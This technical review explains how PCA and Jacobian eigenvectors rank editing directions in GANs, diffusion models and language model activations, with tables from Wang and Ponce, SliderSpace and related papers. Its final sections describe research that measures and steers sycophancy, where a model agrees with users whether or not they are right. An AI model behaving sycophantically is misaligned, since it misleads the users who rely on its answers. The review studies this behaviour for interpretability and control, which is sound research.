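Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, measured how directions affect the finished picture across a range of GANs. They define the distance between two codes as the distance between the images that the codes produce:

$$d(z_1, z_2) = D(G(z_1), G(z_2)) .$$

Mathematicians call this pulling the distance back to the latent space. For a small step $\delta$ from $z_0$, the squared distance is proportional to $\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $d^2$ at $z_0$. If $D$ is the straight-line distance between the images' feature vectors, then $H = J^\top J$ with the usual scaling, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the map from latent code to features, and the eigenvalues of $H$ are squared sensitivities, as before. Wang and Ponce used LPIPS as the distance, so their sensitivities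 measure changes in visual features instead of raw pixels.

At 100 to 1,000 random codes in each model, the eigenvalues of $H$ spanned five to ten orders of magnitude. The table gives some of the results. "Directions for 99%" is the number of eigenvectors whose eigenvalues make up 99 per cent of the total. $Z$ is the space of the random inputs $z$, and PGGAN is an older GAN without a mapping network. The two columns on agreement compare different positions in the latent space.

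| Model and space | Dimensions | Directions for 99% | Agreement, log scale | Agreement, linear scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 256 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| PGGAN faces | 512 | 57 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| StyleGAN faces, $Z$ | 512 | 12 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| StyleGAN faces, $W$ | 512 | 124 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| StyleGAN2 faces, $Z$ | 512 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| StyleGAN2 faces, $W$ | 512 | 153 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

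The difference between $Z$ and $W$ helps to explain why PCA on $W$ works as well as it does. In StyleGAN2, 99 per cent of the sensitivity lies in seven directions in $Z$, but in 153 directions in $W$. Much of the unevenness therefore arises in the mapping network, and PCA on $W$ can detect it. If the generator were equally sensitive to every direction in $W$, latent variance and realised influence would rank the components identically. However, 99 per cent of the sensitivity would then lie in 507 directions rather than 153, so the sensitivities are far from equal. A component with a modest eigenvalue can still matter a good deal if the generator responds strongly to it.

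Trying directions at random reveals little of this. The squared sensitivity of a random direction is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues of $H$. Wang and Ponce show that in $n$ dimensions, its variance over random directions is only $2/(n+2)$ times the variance of the eigenvalues. Suppose half of 512 eigenvalues are 2 and the other half are 0. Half of the eigenvectors then have no effect on the image, yet almost all random directions seem equally good, because their squared sensitivity averages 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.06. In BigGAN, the eigenvalues span more than six orders of magnitude, but the values for random directions have a standard deviation of less than one order of magnitude.

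A random direction can also have much less effect than the strongest ones, because when only a few of hundreds of eigenvalues are large, the average is far below the largest. *JIVE* (2026) finds that random changes barely alter the final image in some recent generators, including diffusion models, and that the leading singular values fall off quickly in the fast, distilled versions.

Wang and Ponce then tested whether a direction with a strong effect at one code also has a strong effect at another. They took the eigenvectors of $H$ at one code, measured their squared sensitivities at a second, and correlated these with the eigenvalues of $H$ at the second code. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.93 for BigGAN and about 0.9 for StyleGAN's $W$. The sensitivities mostly keep their order of magnitude, so a direction that does almost nothing to one image will usually do almost nothing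 to the next. On a linear scale, where the few largest eigenvalues dominate, the correlation was lower in most models. The order among the strongest directions is thus less stable than the division between strong and weak ones, which fits what Ramesh and colleagues saw when they followed the leading eigenvector from different faces. The correlation also depends on how uneven the eigenvalues are, so it is an imperfect way to compare models.

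Wang and Ponce averaged $H$ over many positions to get a single set of directions for a whole model. *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* (2014) had introduced a similar average for classifiers and other functions with one output. This earlier method amounts to PCA, without centring, on the function's gradients instead of its inputs.

Wang and Ponce also found that the later layers of BigGAN strongly amplify the directions that the first few layers amplify most. This alignment disappeared when they shuffled the weights within each layer, so training had evidently produced it. SeFa's assumption is therefore reasonable for a trained BigGAN, although linear algebra alone doesn't guarantee that it holds.

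Many directions have almost no effect on the output, so the angle between two directions can be a poor guide to whether they have the same effect. Let $u$ be a direction that turns the head in a generated image and $q$ one that changes nothing. Moving along $u + q$ turns the head as $u$ does, but more slowly per unit of length, and the angle between $u$ and $u + q$ may be large. Wang and Ponce tested this on editing directions that other researchers had found and labelled in a 512-dimensional GAN. They removed the part of each direction outside the span of the top 60 eigenvectors, and the edits looked very similar to the originals.

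### What people saw

The eigenvalues of $H$ predict how fast a computed distance grows. To find out what people notice, Wang and Ponce recruited 185 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and showed them images from PGGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN2 models of faces and cats. In each trial, a participant saw five random images change along the same direction. The participant said whether any change was visible, estimated its size, and described what the changes had in common. The participant also rated, on scales from 1 to 9, how similar the five changes were and how difficult they were to describe.

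The directions came from the top ten eigenvectors, the bottom ten, or random directions orthogonal to the top fifteen.

| | Top ten | Random, outside the top fifteen | Bottom ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
| Estimated size of the change | 70.3% | 66.8% | 61.5% |
| Consistency over five images (9 = most similar) | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty of describing it (9 = most difficult) | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

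Changes along the top directions were more visible, even though Wang and Ponce moved the codes only a tenth to a fifth as far along them as along the others. The percentages therefore understate the difference. The changes were also more consistent from image to image than those along random directions, but only by 0.3 points on a nine-point scale.

But participants found the top eigenvectors no easier to describe than random directions, even though each random direction mixed more than a hundred eigenvectors from outside the top fifteen. The scores, 4.91 and 4.82, slightly favor the random directions, and the difference is well within chance (P = 0.5). Wang and Ponce conclude that the top eigenvectors are interpretable across images, and they stress the comparison with the bottom ones, which were clearly harder to describe. However, about half the participants could see no change along the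 bottom eigenvectors. The comparison with random directions is therefore more informative about naming, and it gives no sign that greater sensitivity makes a visible change easier to name.

Another result in the paper seems to suggest the opposite. Wang and Ponce examined BigGAN directions from an earlier study, some of which its researchers had been able to interpret. All but one of the interpreted directions had over 95 per cent of their squared length within the span of the top ten eigenvectors. The directions that the researchers could not interpret had 10 per cent on average, compared with about 8 per cent expected for a random direction. However, at a fixed step size, directions outside the top ten may have been harder to interpret only because their effects were too faint to see. The study with participants used longer steps for such directions, and there the top directions had no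 advantage in naming.

### How the choice of distance changes the ranking

The matrix $J^\top J$ weights every output value equally. One can replace it with $J^\top Q J$, where the matrix $Q$ sets how much each kind of change in the output counts. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warns that any flaw in $Q$ carries over to the resulting ranking. For example, a $Q$ built from the features of an ordinary image classifier also gives weight to the tiny changes that fool such classifiers and mean nothing to people.

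For images, the choice between common general-purpose distances made little difference in the models that Wang and Ponce tested. At 100 codes each in BigGAN, PGGAN and StyleGAN2, they computed $H$ from squared pixel differences, from a standard index of structural similarity, and from LPIPS. The entries of the first two matrices had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with those from LPIPS. Wang and Ponce suggest that the generator's layers stretch some directions so much more than others that the final measure of distance has little further effect. The choice mattered more in a GAN trained on piano recordings, where the matrix computed from raw waveforms had a correlation of only 0.53 with the one computed from spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. Reaching 99 per cent of the total took 17 of the 100 directions with waveforms and 2 with spectrograms.

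These image distances all compare whole pictures. The ranking changes much more when someone cares about one aspect of the picture. Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues (2022), in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, compute two Jacobians in StyleGAN2's $W$, one for the features they want to change, $J_c$, and one for the features they want to keep, $J_f$. They then look for the step $\delta$ that solves

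$$\max_{\|\delta\| = \epsilon} \; \delta^\top J_c^\top J_c \, \delta \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \delta^\top J_f^\top J_f \, \delta \approx 0 .$$

In one experiment, $J_c$ described the pixels of the hair, and $J_f$ described the positions of facial landmarks and the output of a face-recognition network. Without the constraint, the directions that changed the hair most also changed the person's identity. With it, different directions ranked highest, and they produced new hairstyles on much the same face. Balakrishnan and colleagues also split the image into coarse and fine detail. For the same faces and the same generator, directions chosen to change the fine detail altered facial features, expression and hair texture, while those chosen to change the coarse detail altered colour, lighting and shading.

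So a large effect on the pixels doesn't imply a large effect on what the picture shows. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) reports that, in a decoder that expands compressed codes into images, the largest singular values appeared to belong to directions that changed fine, high-frequency detail. A ranking headed by such directions would be little help to someone who wants to control the layout of a scene. To predict what viewers notice, one can instead use a measure pulled back from a model of visual responses. *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) cites work in which the extreme eigenvectors of such a measure predicted the most and least noticeable distortions of an image.

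### How far one moves

A Jacobian describes the effect of an infinitesimal step, but a slider moves much further. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared keeping the initial direction with recalculating the allowed directions after every step, which produces a curved path. Over five steps from each of 50 faces, the recalculated paths changed the hair and landmarks about as much as the straight ones but preserved the person's identity better. Images of living rooms sometimes changed abruptly from one step to the next, which no local calculation could have predicted.

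A local measurement can greatly underestimate or overestimate the variance of an output. Suppose a coordinate $g$ has a standard normal distribution, and the output is 0 when $g$ is below 1 and 10 when it is above. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so $JSJ^\top$ computed at a typical code is zero. Yet about 16 per cent of codes lie beyond the jump, and the output has a variance of about 13. If the output is instead $\tanh(20g)$, it rises steeply near zero and then levels off at 1. The slope at $g = 0$ is 20, so the local formula gives a variance of 400, but the true variance is below 1.

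Glasses behave somewhat like the jump, because a face in a photograph either has them or doesn't. Balakrishnan and colleagues observe that the local gradient for such an attribute can be close to zero and lost in noise, so even a search aimed specifically at glasses can fail if it uses only very small steps. They expect a single direction fitted to the whole latent space to work better. Shen and Zhou gave a different explanation for SeFa, that glasses may change too little of the picture to rank high in a search for large variations.

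*Beyond Local Linearity* checks the Jacobian's predictions for image encoders by dividing the actual average squared change, for steps of a given length, by the predicted change. Researchers who want a traversal to look informative often choose the step length by eye. For a diffusion model, *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) uses a range of strengths chosen to show each direction's progressive effect clearly.

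One can also estimate realised influence without derivatives, by taking many random codes and replacing each one's score on the component of interest with the score from another random code. The estimate is half the average squared difference between the generator's outputs before and after the swap. For a linear generator this gives exactly $\lambda_k\|Jv_k\|^2$, and for the output with the jump it gives the correct value of about 13. The swap can create unusual codes if the scores depend strongly on one another, but Härkönen and colleagues found only weak dependence between pairs of scores in StyleGAN2. In their experiment with cats, they ran a version of this test on eight components at once, but did not measure the distance between outputs.

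## Components computed from generated images

PCA on latent codes ranks directions without using the generator's outputs. An alternative is to generate many outputs, describe each one by a vector, and run PCA on those vectors. The outputs reflect both how the codes vary and how sensitive the generator is to those changes, so PCA ranks the components by how much the outputs vary along them. But these components are directions in a space of outputs, and knowing them isn't enough to make the generator change its output in those directions. The components also depend on how the outputs are described as vectors.

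### Pixels and encoders

Raw pixels are a poor description of images for PCA because a single factor of variation can be spread across many components. For example, suppose each image is a row of 100 pixels, all black except for one white pixel at a random position. Only the position varies, so one number describes all the variation. With black as 0 and white as 1, the covariance matrix of the pixels has the eigenvalue 0.01 for 99 directions and 0 for the last. PCA therefore returns 99 equally large components for one factor, and any rotation of those components would be equally valid.

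Adding one small random amount to all the pixels in each image, with a standard deviation of 0.1, as if the lighting flickered, creates a component with a variance of 1, a hundred times that of any other. The flicker then accounts for just over half of the total variance, while the position of the white pixel, the only object in the picture, is spread over 99 components with about 0.5 per cent each. The pixel distance between two images also doesn't depend on how far the object moved, because shifting the white pixel changes two pixels whether it moves one place or ninety.

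An image encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector of features, gives a better description. The usual choice is CLIP. Its developers trained it on captioned images so that the vector for an image lies close to the vector for its caption. Captions rarely mention exact positions, so a small shift in position usually moves the vector very little, while replacing a cat with a dog moves it a long way.

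### From one prompt to a set of sliders

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, use CLIP to make sliders for text-to-image diffusion models. They start with one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and generate about 5,000 images from different random seeds, which fix the starting noise. They also estimate what the finished image will look like at each denoising step $t$. If $x_t$ is the noisy image and $\epsilon_t$ the noise that the model predicts in it, the estimate removes all of that noise at once:

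$$\tilde{x}_{0,t} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is a known constant that falls as the noise level rises. They compute the CLIP vector $\phi(\tilde{x}_{0,t})$ for every seed and step, pool the vectors, and run PCA on them. Early estimates are blurrier than late ones, so some of the pooled variance may come from how finished the images are.

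Each component $v_i$ is a direction in CLIP's space, and a diffusion model has no input for such a direction. So Gandikota and colleagues train a small add-on for each component, called a low-rank adapter. It changes a layer's weights from $W_0$ to $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. With $r = 1$, which worked best for a fixed amount of training, the change is one column multiplied by one row. The adapters sit in the layers through which the prompt influences the image. Training minimises

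$$1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i) ,$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change in the CLIP vector when the $i$th adapter is switched on. The whole procedure takes Gandikota and colleagues about 65 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

The cosine measures only the direction of the change, so the eigenvalues don't affect the training. Each adapter is trained to produce a change that points exactly along its component, whether that component is the first or the 40th. GANSpace moves codes along directions that already exist in the generator, whereas a SliderSpace slider is a new set of weights. A working slider shows that a small change to the model can produce the effect, but it is weaker evidence that the unmodified model contains a direction for that effect.

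### Do the sliders add variety?

Most of the experiments use SDXL-DMD, a fast model that imitates the slower SDXL in four denoising steps. Such models tend to produce similar images for the same prompt whatever the seed, a fault called mode collapse. Gandikota and colleagues made 32 sliders per concept and switched on three at random for each image. Over 2,500 images per concept, the average distance between images rose, by 40 per cent according to the project page, while the images matched the prompt about as well as before.

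People also compared pairs of image grids and chose which grid was more diverse and which was more useful. The table gives the percentage who chose SliderSpace, so 50 would mean no preference. The last three rows come from a separate experiment on artistic styles, with 64 sliders for the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist".

| SliderSpace against | More diverse | More useful |
|---|---|---|
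| SDXL-DMD | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| SDXL-DMD, prompts expanded by a language model | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| SDXL | 65.3 | 61.2 |
| Prompts naming real artists | 54 | 63 |
| Style names from a language model | 73 | 67 |
| One generic prompt | 87 | 88 |

Beating the unmodified fast model is the easiest of these tests, because switching on three random sliders would add variety even if nobody could interpret them. Beating expanded prompts is harder because they also add variety, and the preference is smaller there.

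For the artistic styles, Gandikota and colleagues generated a reference set of images using the names of 4,388 artists whose styles SDXL can imitate, from a list enthusiasts had compiled by hand. They measured how close other sets of images came to the reference set with FID, which compares the means and covariances of features from an image-recognition network. Lower scores mean closer sets. They report 19.12 for SliderSpace, 32.86 for 64 sliders trained on styles people had chosen in advance, 38.84 for the language model's style names and 76.08 for the generic prompt. Ten components were enough to match the 64 chosen styles, and the gains diminished after about 40.

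Gandikota and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, and these ablations bear more directly on PCA. Without the training objective that ties each slider to its own component, many sliders were redundant or useless. When they applied the method to the diffusion model's own compressed images instead of CLIP vectors, the sliders controlled colour, texture and shape but not meaning, as one would expect from the row of pixels. None of the ablations used random orthogonal directions in CLIP's space, so it remains unclear how much of the variety depends on choosing the directions of greatest variance.

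### What the components describe

SliderSpace's components describe the images generated for one prompt, as one encoder represents them. If the encoder gives an image and its mirror image the same vector, no component can separate faces looking left from faces looking right, even if the model generates equal numbers of both. A change that has little effect on the encoder's vectors gets a small eigenvalue, even if it is obvious to a person.

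Gandikota and colleagues also tried two encoders besides CLIP. DINO-v2, a general-purpose encoder, gave about the same overall diversity as CLIP, with each doing better on some concepts. For the prompt "person", FaceNet, a face-recognition network, gave finer control over faces, with sliders for glasses, wrinkles and cheekbones. These sliders also worked for "police" and "athlete", and to some extent for "dog". The researchers warn that any encoder brings in biases from its training data and may miss culturally specific concepts.

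Component ranks are not very comparable across prompts, since the 50th component for "person" had about as much variance as the 20th for "waterfalls". PCA also subtracts the mean, which removes everything the images have in common. If every picture of a scientist shows a white coat, no component will describe the coat, although it may be the most informative feature of how the model draws scientists.

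PCA finds little variation when a model draws nearly the same image every time for a prompt. For such prompts, Gandikota and colleagues suggest sampling from the slower model that the fast one was trained to imitate, or using a language model to expand the prompts. They generated the images for their concept and art experiments with SDXL, the slower model. The components then describe SDXL's variation, and the adapters add some of it to SDXL-DMD, the fast model. The gain in variety therefore can't show that SDXL-DMD already contained the missing images.

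Orthogonality in CLIP's space doesn't guarantee that the sliders differ in meaning either. For the prompt "car", two of the five sliders shown have labels containing the word "vintage". A language model wrote the labels after looking at pairs of images, and the researchers found some of them doubtful, such as "Black Lab Technician" for a slider that could equally have been labeled "scientist". *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), which also decomposes the vectors of a frozen encoder, cautions that the components are directions of maximum variance and may not be semantic. For labeled data, it offers a different calculation that aligns the directions with the labels.

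### Components inside the denoising network

Researchers had looked for components inside diffusion models before SliderSpace. In 2023, these models usually removed noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy image to a small grid of features and then expands it again. The activations at the narrowest point are called the bottleneck. Kwon and colleagues had found that adding the same vector to the bottleneck changed different images in similar ways, so it was a natural place to repeat GANSpace's analysis of StyleGAN.

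Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, applied PCA to the bottleneck of a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces. The bottleneck has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 values, at every denoising step. They generated many faces, ran PCA separately at each step, and joined the $j$th components of all the steps into one editing direction. PCA does not guarantee that the $j$th component at one step matches the $j$th at the next, because signs are arbitrary and components with similar eigenvalues can swap order. Several of the joined directions still had clear effects, including on pose, age, gender and smile.

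As a control, Haas and colleagues moved the activations equally far along random directions. Short moves changed the face only slightly, and longer ones ruined it. Matching the distance makes this a fairer test than GANSpace's comparison with random axes. However, a random direction in 32,768 dimensions mostly leads away from where the activations normally lie, so the damage is unsurprising. The components were harder to interpret when the models were trained on churches and bedrooms than when they were trained on carefully aligned faces.

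The bottleneck holds only part of the image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two faces, features such as gender switched between the images but the backgrounds stayed. A U-Net's skip connections also carry information past the bottleneck. PCA on the bottleneck misses whatever is carried only by those connections, just as PCA on CLIP vectors misses what CLIP doesn't encode.

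### Directions for one image at one step

Haas and colleagues saw only one component that was confined to one part of the face, and it changed the smile. The others changed the whole face, and none closed the eyes, perhaps because closed eyes are rare. If 2 per cent of faces have closed eyes, the difference in activations between open and closed eyes adds only about 2 per cent of its squared length to the variance, however strongly the rest of the network would respond to it.

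So they looked for the directions in the bottleneck that most change the predicted noise for one image at one step. These are the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian $J$. This matrix has about six billion entries, too many to handle directly, but power iteration can find the vectors without storing it. The method starts with a few random vectors, repeatedly multiplies them by $J^\top J$, and makes them orthogonal again after each round, until they converge to the leading singular vectors. Automatic differentiation computes each product.

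The directions found this way opened and closed the eyes and raised the eyebrows. Each came from a single image but had similar effects on other faces. Haas and colleagues made these edits by applying a direction from one denoising step at every step, so the finished image reflects more than the local change that the Jacobian measures.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used a different Jacobian, for the map from the noisy image to the bottleneck. Its leading right singular vectors are the directions in which a small change to the noisy image changes the bottleneck most. Park and colleagues called these vectors a local basis. To edit an image, they moved the noisy image along one of them at a single denoising step, then finished the denoising.

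Denoising starts from pure noise at step $T$, and $0.6T$ is a later step with less noise. Edits at $T$ changed coarse attributes such as age or species, while edits at $0.6T$ changed details such as expression. The local bases of different images were most similar at $T$ and became less similar as denoising went on. A direction from one image therefore worked well on others at $T$ and less well at $0.6T$. With the prompt "lion", all the top directions made the picture more lion-like. Similar prompts gave similar bases, but the prompt's influence weakened after about $0.7T$.

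A direction in a local basis is specific to an image, a step and a prompt, so a name that fits it there may not fit for another image, step or prompt. Local directions can also entangle attributes. One of Park and colleagues' directions added a beard and turned a woman into a man, which they attributed to the scarcity of bearded women in the training data. Directions computed from labelled examples can be entangled too. Haas and colleagues computed a direction for glasses from labelled faces, and it changed CLIP's score for age by 0.68 and its score for glasses by only 0.32.

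### Keeping a change in one region

A user who wants to change only the eyes can restrict the Jacobian to the pixels around them, as Haas and colleagues did. This finds the directions that change the eye region most, but doesn't limit how much they change the rest of the image. If one direction brightens the whole face and changes the eye region by 4 units per step, and another closes the eyelids and changes the region by 1, the restricted Jacobian ranks the brightening first.

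Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, addressed this by dividing the image into regions and splitting each region's Jacobian into two parts:

$$J^{(i)} \approx C^{(i)} + A^{(i)} .$$

The joint parts $C^{(i)}$ all respond to the same set of directions in the bottleneck, and each individual part $A^{(i)}$ responds only to directions orthogonal to that set. In the example, the brightening goes into the joint part, so the leading individual direction for the eyes changes the eyelids. Kouzelis and colleagues used 30 joint directions and 5 individual ones per region. With too few joint directions, an edit to the eyes also changed the mouth and a hairband.

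They tested four edits on 5,000 photographs of celebrities. The table gives the size of the pixel change outside the chosen region divided by the size of the change inside it, so lower is better.

| Edit | Jacobian of the whole image | Jacobian of the region | Individual part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close eyes | 5.18 | 3.66 | 2.87 |
| Smile | 4.30 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| Red lips | 6.61 | 4.32 | 3.26 |
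| Gaze | 4.05 | 3.53 | 3.07 |

Even the best ratios are well above 1, because the rest of the image is so much larger than the region. If a region covered 4 per cent of the image and every pixel changed equally, the ratio would be about 4.9. The edits are more local than before but far from confined to the region. The first column is Kouzelis and colleagues' implementation of Haas and colleagues' method, with directions picked from four faces. The other two columns both use directions from a single face, so the gap between them is cleaner evidence for the split.

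Kouzelis and colleagues' directions came from $0.6T$ and still worked on other images. This doesn't necessarily contradict Park and colleagues' results, because the two groups used different Jacobians, and Kouzelis and colleagues applied each direction at every step instead of once.

### Successors without an outside encoder

Methods that depend on a U-Net's bottleneck can't be applied directly to newer image generators such as Flux, which use transformers. SliderSpace works with both designs because it needs only images and some adaptable weights from the generator, but it also depends on CLIP. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) computes its directions without CLIP, from the diffusion model's own gradients.

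They generate 10,000 images of a concept, such as "elf", from one prompt and repeatedly pick two of them. They add noise to the first image, let the model estimate the clean version $f$, and measure the squared difference between $f$ and the second image $z$, both in compressed form. The gradient of this difference with respect to the vector $e$ that represents the word "elf" is

$$g = 2J^\top (f - z) ,$$

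where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the estimate with respect to $e$. After collecting 10,000 such gradients, they run PCA on them, or train a sparse autoencoder, which writes each gradient as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. They can add the resulting directions straight to $e$, so they need no adapters. One direction might move the elves towards Christmas helpers, another towards armoured warriors.

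The formula for $g$ shows that the components depend both on how the images vary and on what the word's vector can change. If $J$ were the same for every pair, the covariance of the gradients would be $4J^\top D J$, where $D$ is the covariance of the differences $f - z$. If those differences also had equal variance in every direction, the components would be the right singular vectors of $J$, a local basis like those of 2023. In practice, $D$ gives more weight to the directions in which the images differ most. The method compares compressed images value by value, the kind of description that gave SliderSpace sliders for colour and shape, but multiplying by $J^\top$ removes any difference that changing the word's vector can't produce.

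Skierś and colleagues tested the method on a small diffusion model that draws squares, triangles and circles, where they knew which directions in the input controlled size, colour and position. The components covered 94 to 97 per cent of the correct subspace for each shape. About 95 per cent of the space they spanned lay inside the correct subspace for squares and triangles, but only 73 per cent did for circles. This test evaluates the subspace as a whole, so PCA could find the right subspace and still return components that each mix size with colour.

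*Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) applies repeated sampling of one prompt to a language model. It generates 30 responses, records activations from the model's second-to-last layer, and keeps the top two principal components. A small language model then names them. Thirty responses are few compared with the number of activation dimensions, so another 30 might well give different components.

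## Components of language model activations

Researchers can sample an image generator's codes at random, but to get activations from a language model, they have to choose text for it to process. Some record activations over a broad sample of text and run PCA on all of them. Others pick a list of conditions, such as roles for the model to play, average the activations within each condition, and run PCA on the averages. Others write pairs of contrasting prompts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and run PCA on the differences.

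These choices can give different components for the same layer. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the topic of the text and one for its tone. Topic has a variance of 50. Tone has a variance of 4 between roles and 1 between responses in the same role. Over all the text the variances are 50 and 5, so topic is the first component. But if every role answers the same large set of questions, the average topic is the same for every role, and PCA on the role averages finds a variance of about 4 for tone and almost none for topic. Subtracting the activations for two answers to the same question also cancels the topic.

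A person who chooses conditions or pairs is already deciding what the calculation ignores, even without labelling any activations. Nobody makes that choice with general text, and the largest variances may come from things nobody wanted to study. Barez and colleagues add that much of the interesting information in activations depends on context, so variance over the whole distribution can miss it.

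### Contrasting prompts

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, popularised PCA on differences as a way to find directions for concepts such as honesty, morality and emotion. They call their method linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. To find a direction for a concept, they put many passages into a template that asks the model how much of the concept each passage contains, and record the activations. For what they call a function, such as lying, they write one prompt that requires the model to perform it and a reference prompt that doesn't. They then run PCA on differences between activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, writes this step as

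$$v = \mathrm{PCA}\left(A^{(i)} - A^{(j)}\right),$$

where $A^{(i)}$ and $A^{(j)}$ are the activations for two inputs and $v$ is the first component. An activation's dot product with $v$ then serves as a reading of the concept, and adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations steers the model.

Zou and colleagues found that even unlabelled passages, or passages the model had written itself, could produce clear differences when used with the template, while striking passages without it might not. They avoid labels by default, partly because labels carry the biases of the people who write them. PCA is run without specifying which passage in a pair contains more of the concept, so someone still has to find out which end of the component means "more honest".

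On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Zou and colleagues report a gain of 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model without using labels. This result is for their whole procedure, including the prompts, so we can't tell from it whether PCA was a better choice than a simpler calculation on the same activations, and there is reason to suspect it often isn't.

### How centring can remove the concept

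Suppose each pair consists of an honest and a dishonest response, and the researcher always subtracts the dishonest activation from the honest one. The first coordinate of each difference is honesty, and the second is a nuisance feature, such as formality. The differences have mean $m = (2, 0)$ and variance 1 along the first axis and 3 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. These four differences have exactly those statistics: $(3, \sqrt3)$, $(3, -\sqrt3)$, $(1, \sqrt3)$ and $(1, -\sqrt3)$.

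Without centring, PCA uses the average square along each direction, which is the variance plus the square of the mean. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the differences,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top = \Sigma + m m^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The values are 5 for honesty and 3 for the nuisance, so honesty comes first. But ordinary PCA software starts by subtracting the mean, which changes the values to 1 and 3 and puts the nuisance first. The order changes because all four differences point towards honesty, and centring removes what they have in common.

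One remedy is to skip the centring. Another is to reverse the sign of every other difference, as Zou and colleagues do for functions. The average is then zero, so centring changes nothing. Reversing a sign does not change the squares and products, so the values stay at 5 and 3.

Pairing the examples at random is a weaker remedy. About half of the pairs then contain two honest responses or two dishonest ones, so the mean difference contributes 2 instead of 4. If the noise stays the same, both values are 3. In practice the noise would probably grow, because the two prompts in a random pair no longer share a topic.

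Even uncentred PCA fails if the nuisance varies enough. If the second axis has a variance of 6, the values are 5 and 6 without centring and 1 and 6 with it, so the nuisance is the first component either way.

Taking the average difference avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on which variance is larger. It gives $(2, 0)$ in all of these cases, with an error that shrinks as the number of pairs grows. With 100 pairs and a nuisance variance of 6, the standard error along the second axis is $\sqrt{6/100} \approx 0.24$, which would typically tilt the estimated direction by about 7 degrees. However, the average also includes anything else that differs systematically within the pairs. If the honest responses were also more formal on average, $m$ might be $(2, 1)$, and adding more pairs wouldn't correct it.

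PCA makes more sense than the mean difference if nobody knows which member of each pair has more of the concept, or if the pairs differ in several ways and the researcher wants more than one direction. The mean difference uses the order within each pair when it is known, which PCA ignores.

### Components from a study of sycophancy

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, centre the differences in activations between paired prompts. They built 200 pairs from multiple-choice questions to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. In both prompts of a pair, the user states a preferred answer and the text ends with "Answer: (A)". In one prompt, option A is the user's preference. In the other, the options are reordered so that A is the answer the model gives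 when no user has expressed an opinion. Because the last few tokens are identical, the difference in activations can't come from the answer's letter.

Chen and colleagues subtract the average difference and keep the top 100 components for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the top 150 for Gemma 2 9B. These components describe how the pairs deviate from the average. Apart from its length, the average is the steering vector of one of their baselines, contrastive activation addition. Two hundred centred differences vary along at most 199 directions, so Chen and colleagues keep between half and three quarters of the directions their sample could reveal. So large a subspace may well overlap with the average difference, but the calculation doesn't select for that overlap.

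To steer, they stretch activations instead of adding a vector. They split $h - \mu$, where $h$ is an activation and $\mu$ the average difference, into a part $s$ inside the subspace and a remainder $r$, and compute

$$\tilde h = \mu + \beta^2 s + \beta r .$$

The models became more honest overall with $\beta$ above 1 and more sycophantic with $\beta$ below 1. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between $\beta$ and honesty averaged 0.92, compared with −0.12 for contrastive activation addition and 0.46 for prompts that contained worked examples. On two sets of open-ended questions, the correlation averaged 0.94, though with only 30 examples per model and set.

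The control is impressive, but its connection to the components is less clear. Stretching enlarges an activation's score on a component whether the score is positive or negative, so the formula doesn't push towards either end, and Chen and colleagues describe the effect without claiming a mechanism. The result also depends on the exact formula. The correlation fell to 0.09 when they changed the number of components and to 0.14 when they raised the exponent on $s$ from 2 to 2.5. It fell to −0.21 when they dropped the remainder $r$, because the models often stopped giving usable answers at extreme settings. None of these ablations replaced the components with random directions, which would have tested whether this subspace in particular matters.

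Chen and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the components contain. This technique treats a direction as if it were the network's final activation and lists the tokens whose scores it would raise most. They applied it to both ends of the top ten components in each model. One end favoured analytical words, such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "false", while the other favoured words of agreement, such as "indeed", "truly" and "sure". The agreement end also favoured rare fragments of code, such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown", which have no clear connection with sycophancy.

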